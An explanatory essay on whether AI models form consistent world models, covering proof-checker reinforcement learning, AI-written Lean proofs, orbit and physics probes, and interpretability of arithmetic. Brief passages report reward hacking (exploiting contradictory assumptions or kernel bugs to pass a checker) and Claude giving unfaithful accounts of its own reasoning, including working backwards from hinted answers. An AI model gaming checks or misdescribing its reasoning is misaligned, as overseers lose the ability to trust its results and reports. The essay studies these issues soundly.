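Developers also use the checker's verdicts to train the network through reinforcement learning. The network writes several attempts at a problem, and the checker scores each one 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In one common version, each attempt is weighted by its score minus the group's average. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the successes get a weight of +0.75 and the failures −0.25.

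If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the network learns nothing from that problem. A network that succeeds once in 100 tries would succeed at least once in only about 8 per cent of such groups. The quality of the generator therefore determines how much computation both training and search need. Mathematics suits this method because the kernel provides what lecture notes from an MIT course call "an unambiguous success criterion", which informal reasoning lacks.

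But the score depends only on the checker's verdict, and a checker that compares only final answers can reward a wrong method. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct and would get full marks, but crossing out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9, when the answer is 1/3. Crossing out digits would soon score badly in training on thousands of different fractions, so varied problems do push a network towards general rules, but only as far as those problems require. Similarly, training on legal moves put little pressure on Othello networks to distinguish boards that allow the same moves.

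A proof checker would reject the crossing-out step, but networks can find other shortcuts. According to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) gave a simple example in which contradictory assumptions placed just before a theorem make it provable, whatever it states. A network could also exploit a bug in the kernel. Rute added that AI systems had rarely done such things so far.

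It is harder to tell whether training on checked answers makes models more consistent in general. In the study of potemkin understanding, o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason through problems, rarely contradicted itself about its own examples but did not stand out when it graded exam answers. Training on checkable problems was routine by the time of the later experiments with coloured grids, but the models still often failed to use one rule across related tasks. Neither study was designed to isolate the effect of the training. Reasoning before each answer could also have removed contradictions from o3-mini's answers without changing the network's internal model. These results are weak evidence that training makes a model more dependable on the tasks that the checker scores, with less effect elsewhere.

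### VP ≠ VNP

The best evidence for the view comes from proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about how many additions and multiplications it takes to calculate quantities such as the determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, and the two differ only in their plus and minus signs.

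The signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find that determinant in a few thousand operations. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of operations it needs eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that for more than 40 years nobody had proved a bound for the permanent higher than roughly *m*² log *m*, where *m* is the number of rows.

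Anthropic's proof is a 70-page paper credited only to its language model, Claude. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean version has 324 files and about 73,000 lines. OpenAI's Lean version is about six times as long. The Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) says the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

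These proofs count against the strongest form of the view, that almost any generator will do if the checker is good enough. The models had no human proof to follow, and a checker could reject a bad argument for the new bound but could not suggest a good one. Because there are far too many possible arguments for blind search, the models must have been very good at choosing which ones to try. This does not show that they had a consistent world model, because a finished proof leaves out the failed attempts, which may have contradicted each other many times.

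### Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the task was to turn known mathematics into Lean. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, from Anthropic, describes a run of about 11 days that ended with 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code. Dozens of copies of Claude each worked on a part of the proof. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. For comparison, Hales estimates that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour.

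Having a checker did not prevent several early attempts from failing. Anthropic says they failed because the agents quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that the Columbia University research group DAPLab built with two collaborators (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me keeps a graph of mathematical statements, each linked by Lean proofs to the statements it relies on, so an agent could look up what the others had proved and what remained open.

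The agents had lost their place much as the taxi network did, and Anthropic's team dealt with this by recording their place outside the network. The result supports a modified version of the view, that a checker and a reliable record can together make up for a model that loses its place.

Prove2Me checks each proof separately, assuming that the statements the proof relies on are true. Two theorems that relied on each other could therefore both pass, even though neither had been proved. To rule this out, the team rebuilt the whole tree as a single Lean project, where such circular reasoning is impossible. The team also ran the proof through a second kernel, nanoda.

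Some of the excerpts Anthropic published from the agents' reasoning contain contradictions. One agent needed the class number of a number system, a whole number that measures an aspect of the system's structure. It wrote that the number was 1, noticed that this did not fit a formula it knew, wrote 1 again, and settled on 2 after listing the cases. On the last day, an agent cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation and then corrected the step. The mistake is like going from 2² = (−2)² to 2 = −2. Less than three hours later, an agent withdrew its approval of a lemma after another agent objected, because the approval had rested on the same mistake.

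The same network thus applied a rule correctly in one place and wrongly in another, while the project still reached a correct proof. This fairly directly supports the view that a checker makes inconsistency tolerable. But the excerpts are written reasoning, which may differ from what the network represents internally, and Claude chose most of them.

The agents also did work that Lean could not do. Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written. One false lemma passed a review because the reviewer had argued about a case without calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone wrote a proof that relied on the lemma. Without these checks, agents could have spent days trying to prove false statements.

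The finished proof is correct but disorganised. According to an assessment Claude wrote two weeks later, roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. More than 300 files contain the same basic lemma. A mathematician with one organised picture of the subject would have proved it once and cited it afterwards. But Prove2Me had the agents prove each theorem in isolation, so the repetition may come from the platform rather than the model.

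### The classification of finite simple groups

People were more closely involved in the work on the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, which started from a blueprint the company gave them. Cureton and colleagues counted 715 papers and books as sources for that blueprint.

Translating this literature into Lean exposed many small faults, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing conditions. Axiom also counts 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed more than a minor repair. A model that only paraphrased the literature would have repeated those faults, and Lean would have rejected the result. The agents and the people directing them had to find arguments that worked. It is hard to say how much of this the models could have done alone, because the company's mathematicians were available to help when a published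 argument failed.

Another team, mostly from Tsinghua University, has been working towards the same classification with a system it built called FormaTheoria. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that by August the system had proved four major theorems. The proofs form a network of 30,298 mathematical statements, in which the longest chain of dependence has 458 levels. Checking every level prevents undetected errors from accumulating along the chain. If each level had a 1 per cent chance of containing such an error, the whole chain would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being sound.

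FormaTheoria works directly from old papers and books, and the team treats faithfulness to the source and correctness of the proof as separate problems. The system had to resolve a conflict between the definitions in two classic texts. It stops on doubtful cases and passes them to people.

### What a checker cannot decide

All of these projects depend on a formal statement that matches what people meant. Lean's reference manual explicitly makes this a condition for trusting an accepted proof.

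A formal statement can misstate the intended theorem, as the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros does. It can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is a theorem because there are no such numbers and therefore no exceptions. If a mistaken definition makes a theorem's conditions impossible to meet, Lean will accept a proof of the theorem even though it applies to nothing.

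This danger is small for Fermat's Last Theorem. The final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, and Anthropic's team used the comparator to confirm that it matched a reference file written using only Mathlib. A badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof could make the work harder without changing what the final statement means.

The classification is different, because its final statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena argues that the strongest evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If the definition of one of the sporadic groups were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list. It would then be a counterexample, so no proof could exist. This argument is good, but it only covers errors that leave a real group out. If a mistaken definition added an extra group to the list, the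 theorem would be weaker than intended but still provable.

Sometimes the formal statement plainly covers less than the paper does. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena estimates that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the proof had passed Lean could easily assume it did.

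Mathematicians also cannot use a checker to decide which questions are worth asking. Lean accepts both a proof that 38 is greater than 37 and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People chose the famous theorems of 2026 because generations of mathematicians had already decided they mattered.

In physics, a calculation can also be correct when the theory behind it is not. Hales lists among the year's formal proofs a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water. OpenAI proved that, with a suitable outside force, some quantity in a solution can grow without limit in a finite time. Lean can verify this result about the equations, but it cannot establish that water would do the same, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous and water consists of molecules.

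Measurements can fill this gap only where someone has made them. Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½*mv*², is too low by less than 0.01 per cent at 1 per cent of the speed of light, but at 80 per cent it gives less than half the true value. A checker built from experiments on slow objects, accurate to one part in a thousand, would pass Newton's formula, Einstein's, and a network that had only fitted a curve to the measurements.

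## Does accurate prediction in physics bring the right laws with it?

Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion are the best-known example of formulas that fit the measurements but fail when conditions change. In the early 1600s, Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His laws predicted planetary positions very well but gave no cause for the motion. Isaac Newton later derived the same ellipses from a force between any two masses, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². For a planet that nothing disturbs, both accounts give practically the same positions, so we can't tell from accurate predictions of such orbits which account produced them.

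The difference appears when something happens to the star. Take a planet on a circular orbit, in units where the radius *r*, the planet's speed *v* and *GM* (the gravitational constant times the star's mass) all equal 1. The planet's energy per unit of mass is:

*E* = ½*v*² − *GM*/*r* = ½ − 1 = −½

A negative total means that the planet cannot escape. Now suppose the star suddenly loses half its mass. The planet's position and speed are the same as a moment earlier, but *GM* has fallen to ½, so *E* = ½ − ½ = 0, which is just enough energy to escape. By the time the planet would have completed another circle, it is about 3.7 times as far from the star as before and still moving away. A program that fits a curve to the planet's past positions would instead predict that the planet is back where it started.

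Kepler's laws don't cover this case because they contain no term for the star's mass. In Newton's theory, the ratio in Kepler's third law (year squared over distance cubed) is 4π²/*GM*, so it changes with the star's mass, *M*.

### How the inductive bias probe works

A network that predicts orbits could be using something like Kepler's laws, something like Newton's, or something else entirely. To find out which, Vafa and colleagues gave such a network a new task with very few examples. With so few examples, any learner has to guess how the pattern continues, and its guesses show which cases it treats as similar. Someone who thinks in Newtonian terms would expect two planets with the same masses, positions and velocities to behave alike, whatever their histories.

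The researchers call this method, which they also used on the walker's line and on Othello, an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read the network's internal activity. Let *D* be a small set of examples whose labels depend only on the state, and let *m*_D be the prediction function that the network arrives at after brief training on *D*. The researchers repeat this training with many different sets of labels and calculate two scores:

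R-IB = E[ **1**(*m*_D(*X*ᵢ), *m*_D(*X*ⱼ)) | φ(*X*ᵢ) = φ(*X*ⱼ) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ **1**(*m*_D(*X*ᵢ), *m*_D(*X*ⱼ)) | φ(*X*ᵢ) ≠ φ(*X*ⱼ) ]

Here E is an average over sets of labels and pairs of inputs, φ gives the state of an input, and **1** equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't. R-IB measures how well the network respects state, and D-IB measures how well it distinguishes states. Suppose a network gives matching labels to 90 of 100 pairs of histories that end at the same position on the walker's line, and to 60 of 100 pairs that end at different positions. Its R-IB is 0.9 and its D-IB is 0.4. Because the labels are random, even a perfect learner would give different positions the same label about half the time, so the researchers rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.

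Two planets almost never have exactly the same state, so orbits need a continuous version of the test. For each pair of inputs, Vafa and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the network's two predictions across 100 sets of labels. They compared this with the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. If the network generalised from the Newtonian state, pairs that got similar predictions from the oracle would also get similar predictions from the network.

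The method can only test a state description that a researcher supplies. A low score shows that a network does not generalise in line with Newton's laws, but not what it does instead.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

The orbit network was a transformer with 109 million parameters. It was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and received only their positions at intervals of a week or six months. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from repeating the last known position.

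The network did poorly on the inductive bias probe. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to output the force on a planet. They began with the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The network predicted the force poorly at the other points, even though the researchers had scaled the largest force in each orbit to 1, so the predictions did not require any masses. In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to reproduce a set of numbers. It produced five different formulas from five samples of the network's predictions.

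| Source of the forces | Formula for the force, up to a constant | Quantities it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² | both masses, distance |
| Network, sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) | one mass, distance |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) | one mass |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) | one mass |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) | one mass, distance |
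| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) | one mass |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The search method could find the right law. It recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers applied it to an oracle that received the true state and averaged the forces from the two most similar known cases.

The table is good evidence that the predicted forces do not follow Newton's law, but poor evidence about what the network computes. It does not show that the network contains five strange laws of gravity. A program that must return a formula will return one even when the predictions follow no law, and a different sample of errors will then produce a different formula.

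The comparison with the oracle is also slightly unfair, because the oracle received the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the planet's positions don't reveal it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both bodies moved noticeably. The fitted formula, *F* ∝ *m*₁/exp(*r*), was again wrong.

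### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of this failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The network represented each token by a list of numbers that were random at first, so the lists for two neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

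It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a linear function to read the coordinates from these lists and got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network cannot calculate a force that depends on distance without a good map of space. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the network's position forecasts were nearly perfect, and it may have held more accurate positions in a form a linear function could not read.

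In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, the error in the map followed a regular pattern:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *D*^(−1.15) × *V*^(1.33)

*D* is the number of training tokens and *V* the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. The network therefore needs far more data to learn where finer bins are.

Liu and colleagues made three changes. First, they gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it no longer had to learn a map. This caused small errors to accumulate when the network predicted from its own earlier predictions, and simulated planets often fell into the star or flew off. To prevent this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. Finally, they limited how many past positions it could use.

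The limit follows from Newton's second law. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately:

*r*(next) ≈ 2*r*(now) − *r*(before) + *a*Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration *a* bends it towards the star. The two latest positions and the force are therefore enough to predict the next position. The network's internal activity represented the ellipse when it was given 100 positions, but represented the force when it was given only two.

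| Positions the network could see | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

This result is good evidence that transformers can represent forces. It is less surprising than it first appears, though, because a network that has only two positions must compute how far the path bends, which is nearly the same as computing the force. As with any probe, the result doesn't establish whether the network uses its representation of the force.

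The network that fitted ellipses also predicted more accurately over long periods. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. So on ordinary orbits, training for accuracy if anything favors fitting Kepler's ellipses over calculating Newton's forces.

Any advantage of learning the right laws must therefore appear in transfer, when the conditions or the task change. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network can handle situations unlike its training only if it has learned the underlying mechanism.

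The example of the star that loses half its mass suggests that representing forces would not be enough. *GM* was always 1 in the simulations, so nothing in the training data linked the force to the star's mass. Immediately after the loss, the planet's last two positions are the same as they would have been without it. A network that sees only those positions would calculate the old force and continue the circle, just as the curve-fitter does. To detect the change, it would need either a third position, which would show how sharply the path now bends, or the star's mass as a separate input. It would also need training on stars of different masses.

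Vafa and colleagues measured transfer in Othello, where networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on new questions about the board. But training the transformer on legal moves made it worse at distinguishing boards while raising its accuracy on which colour had more discs from 75 to 96 per cent. The probe predicts transfer imperfectly even in Othello, and nobody has shown a link between probe scores and transfer for orbits.

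### Models that have read the textbook

A network trained only on orbits has to infer the law of gravity from the data. Large language models are trained on text that states Newton's law many times, so the question is whether they use it when the prompt doesn't mention it.

In an appendix to the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three models from 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a star, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the other values. They did not tell the models what the numbers measured. Most of the predictions were poor in the five planetary systems tested.

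The researchers' sample prompt shows that the task was possible. At the position (−26.06, −7.01), the number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ and the squared distance from the star is about 728, so their product is 0.0212. If the number falls with the square of the distance, its value at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), should be 0.0212 divided by 656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The models could have checked this guess against the other known values. All three could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed because they didn't recognise that it applied. However, the experiment was small, and newer models may do much better.

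Tests of even older models show how a rule of thumb can take the place of the physics. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) asked GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of GPT-4 that also processes images to work out the mechanical advantage of pulley systems from the code used to draw them. With an advantage of 4, a person can lift a weight with a quarter of the force but must pull four times as much rope. More pulleys often mean a greater advantage, so counting them can serve as a rule of thumb, but some pulleys only redirect the rope and don't add to the advantage.

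The models gave the exact answer 23 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates depended mainly on the number of pulleys. In a second test, they chose a working system over a jumble of disconnected parts 81 per cent of the time. But two of them did no better than chance when the non-working system was neatly connected but pulling its rope transferred no force to the weight. Models could partly succeed by counting pulleys and noticing disorder, but the correct answer depended on how the parts were connected.

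Despite such results, current models can do difficult physics calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) contains 50 previously unpublished research calculations from across theoretical physics. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of less than three dollars each. Without the web, it got 46. Several of its correct answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

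A model could not get 49 such answers right with a shortcut like counting pulleys, because the problems have definite numerical answers that are hard to guess, and many require adapting a published method to a new case. Weaker models often failed to make that adaptation. On a gravity problem set in four dimensions, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the right earlier paper but used its formulas unchanged, even though they hold only in five dimensions.

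GPT-6 Astra's score is strong evidence that it can apply a known theory consistently through a long calculation, at least when it can write down intermediate results and use other programs for some of the work. The score does not show how the model represents the theory internally, because Chandra and colleagues marked only the final answers and ran each problem once per condition. They also point out that physicists have to construct theories and choose questions before they reach such a calculation.

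The one problem that every model failed was to find the differential equation behind a given curve. This resembles the step from Kepler to Newton, but little can be concluded from it, because it is a single problem and Chandra and colleagues admit that its solution involves some play on the terms in the question.

### Physics that no model has read about

A model cannot simply recall the right law in an invented world. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described three such worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, force equals mass times velocity (*F* = *mv*) rather than mass times acceleration, so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pushes it and stops the instant they let go. Another follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster. In the third, Decay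 World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1 per cent per second.

The models received only observations. They had to infer the rules, state them precisely and predict new cases, with each stage in a separate session. Each model made five attempts per world. The models passed the strict overall test in 6 of 15 attempts for *F* = *mv*, 6 of 15 for Aristotle's physics and none for Decay World.

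The first of these figures understates how well the models did at physics. GPT-5.5 got the physics of the *F* = *mv* world right in all five attempts, but three still failed because the list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. Judged on physics alone, 9 of the 15 attempts passed. Gemini accounted for most of the failures, because in four of its five attempts it went back to the ordinary law that force produces acceleration.

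In Decay World, none of the 60 numerical predictions had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size. In the most common error, a model applied the shrinkage of 1 per cent per second to energy and calculated everything else from that. The energy of a weight on a spring depends on the square of its swing, so a swing of 10 centimetres falls to 3.7 after 100 seconds if the swing itself shrinks by 1 per cent per second, but only to 6.1 if the energy shrinks at that rate. The models' input included an observation that gave 3.7.

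These models often wrote down a rule of steady decay and then calculated with a different one. In conversation, "it gradually dies down" would have sounded right for either rule. When Zhang asked the models to review their own work, they reported no error in 22 of the 30 attempts that contained a physics mistake.

The test has weaknesses. Five attempts per model are too few to rank them, and a single wrong prediction could fail a whole attempt. The rules also banned words such as "friction" and "energy", even in sentences saying they didn't apply. Two language models marked the answers, and when they disagreed, neither was reliably the better judge.

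Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, separated prediction from explanation more directly. Their 22 simulated worlds have altered forces, hidden particles or extra dimensions. A model places particles, observes how they move, then submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. It passes only if the prediction error is below a tenth of the natural variation and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

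GPT-5.5 predicted best, with a typical error of 0.002 compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. But Claude passed half of the worlds within five attempts, while GPT-5.5 passed only 36 per cent. More rounds of experiments kept reducing GPT-5.5's prediction error after its explanations had stopped improving. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on one kind of law early and then adjust the numbers.

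Of all the evidence from large models, this comes closest to the contrast between Kepler and Newton. A model could predict very accurately on average and still miss what was happening in many worlds. That finding matters more than the comparison between models. The average explanation scores were almost the same, 0.61 and 0.59, and another Claude model graded them, so they don't establish that Claude understood more.

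Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models even less help in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls, boxes and one altered physical law, and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7 per cent of its attempts. The other 11 models never did. Telling GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be unusual and giving it a clue raised its rate to 28.6 per cent.

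The same model solved 49 of the 50 research calculations. Its reports from the rooms were usually accurate, with 97.6 per cent supported by the evidence, but they were often incomplete. In one room, for example, it showed that two red balls attracted each other but didn't establish how the force changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. It typically stopped after about 40 of its 100 turns, and raising the limit to 500 made no difference. Much of the gap may therefore come from stopping early and choosing too few experiments, rather than from an inconsistent picture of the rooms.

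### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment on orbits would begin with networks that predict ordinary orbits equally well but differ in whether their internal activity describes forces or ellipses. All of them would receive the star's mass as an input and would train on stars of many different masses, but never on a star whose mass changed. The researchers would then reduce the star's mass suddenly. For the planet in the opening example, Newton's law gives these results:

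| Mass the star loses | Farthest distance from the star | Length of the year, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 25% | 2 | 2.12 |
| 40% | 5 | 6.71 |
| 50% | no limit | the planet never returns |

A network that applies one law of force should get the whole table about right without further training, while one that merely fits curves should get only the first row right. To test whether a network uses its internal force signal, the researchers could also halve that signal and check whether the predicted planet then moves as it would under half the force. They could also count how many examples each network needs to learn a new quantity, such as the planet's energy. If the networks that represent forces had no advantage in any of these tests, there would be little practical reason to want Newtonian forces represented in a network that only has to predict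 orbits.

For language models, the most useful test would ask many numerical questions about one invented law, each in a separate conversation, and mark the answers with a program. Each likely mistake should produce a recognisable answer, like the swing of 6.1 centimetres in Decay World. A model's world model would be consistent but incorrect if its wrong answers all followed from one mistaken law, and inconsistent if they followed from different laws in different conversations. People would need to answer the same questions for comparison, because many physics students also know a law but fail to use it.

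## Do models that are good at mathematics hold one consistent picture of it?

Addition is an easier setting than physics for studying whether a model applies one law or several, because everyone agrees on the law, every intermediate step has a name, and researchers can examine small networks while they add.

### How a network adds 36 and 59

A network turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in several of the models studied here. These numbers work like coordinates, so the token "36" becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, called activation space. Researchers can then look for the shape that the points for 0 to 99 form.

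Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that these points lie on a line and several circles at once. The line records a number's size. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 46 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. A circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring, and their formula for a number *a* extends this to four circles:

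helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

*C* is a table of coefficients that the researchers fitted to the network's activity.

Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles. On the period-10 circle each unit is 36 degrees, so after dropping full turns, 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180, the position of 5. On the period-100 circle each unit is only 3.6 degrees, and the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. That circle would be enough by itself if the network were perfectly precise, but an error of four degrees changes the answer by one. Neighbouring numbers are much farther apart on the circles with shorter periods, so those circles help to pick out the right answer.

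Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku did the same sum. The network used two routes at once. One added something near 36 to something near 60 and got roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, looking up that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no such procedure in the computation they had traced. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

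Both methods give 95, so this mismatch doesn't make the arithmetic inconsistent, but it does mean that a model's description of its method is poor evidence about its internal picture of mathematics. Claude gave its explanation after the answer. If a model instead writes out the carrying first, it can read those digits when it produces the answer, so it may actually use the school method.

The steps a model writes before its answer can also be misleading. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they hinted at an answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. The missing trace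 is the weakest of these findings, because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### Rules of thumb or trigonometry

Researchers disagree about what to call such a mechanism. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Llama 3 and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They called the mechanism a bag of heuristics, much as others have described networks that play Othello.

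The main method was activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and saves the activity of one component. The researcher then inserts that activity while the network solves another problem, such as 226 − 68, and measures how far the answer shifts. The components identified this way accounted for 96 per cent of the network's performance on arithmetic. About 200 units were enough in each of the middle and late layers.

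Nikankin and colleagues then looked at when each of these units was active. One responded to subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the score of answers in that range. Such units could find 158 only by working in combination. The researchers classified 91 per cent of the most important units as heuristics of this kind. Patching supports the claim that the units matter. The classification is less certain, because it depends on the researchers' own list of patterns and on the 60 per cent overlap they required.

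Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B as well as Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the networks use an algorithm. To test whether GPT-J used the helix, they replaced its activity for a number with the nearest fitted point on the helix. At the best layer, this had 86 per cent of the effect of inserting the real activity, compared with 37 per cent for a fitted polynomial curve. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, so it is probably only part of how the network represents a number.

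The two accounts conflict less than their names suggest. A unit that responds to every sum ending in 5 is both a rule of thumb covering a tenth of all sums and a detector for one position on the period-10 circle. Consistency depends on whether the units cover every case and whether the network uses the same ones whenever it adds.

### Six months after August

There is good evidence that networks reuse the same components for arithmetic in different contexts. Anthropic's researchers found that the part of Claude that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and lists of academic references. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude predicted the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

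*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test, in which Llama 3.1 8B answered questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and then converted 14 to February. It did this even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could have found the answer by moving six places round it.

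The researchers established this by moving activity between tasks. When they inserted the activity for "6 + 8" into a question about months, the network tended to answer "February". With the activity for "six months after August" inserted into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer "14". Weekdays and hours worked similarly. Only 28 units in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, did most of the adding for all these tasks. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other units of that kind in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 units fell into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group's combined output pointed to the right position on its circle.

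The network therefore treats a sum in nearly the same way however it is worded, but it still makes mistakes. It gave the wrong month when asked what comes twenty months after October, yet when Feucht and colleagues inserted its activity from that question into an ordinary sum, it usually produced 30, the correct total. Across the month questions the network had answered wrongly, this procedure recovered the correct total 63 per cent of the time. So the network often added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not examine how it does that last step, and they studied only one fairly small model.

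### Shapes that may do no work

A circle in a network's activity is not enough to show that the network uses it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the coordinates that many systems assign to the numbers 0 to 999. They found these patterns in every system, from current language models to word lists made by much older methods, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text, which involves no network.

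Fu and colleagues then trained probes to read a number's last digit from its coordinates. On a transformer they had trained themselves, with about 300 million parameters, the probe identified the digit about 87 per cent of the time. On an LSTM trained on the same text, the probe did no better than guessing, although the pattern with period 10 was stronger in the LSTM. They proved that a network can have such a pattern even when a simple probe cannot read the digit. For example, a network might record only a number's size. Numbers ending in 4 are on average one larger than numbers ending in 3, so the two groups would differ in a regular way, but each group is spread over the entire range, so a simple probe could not separate them.

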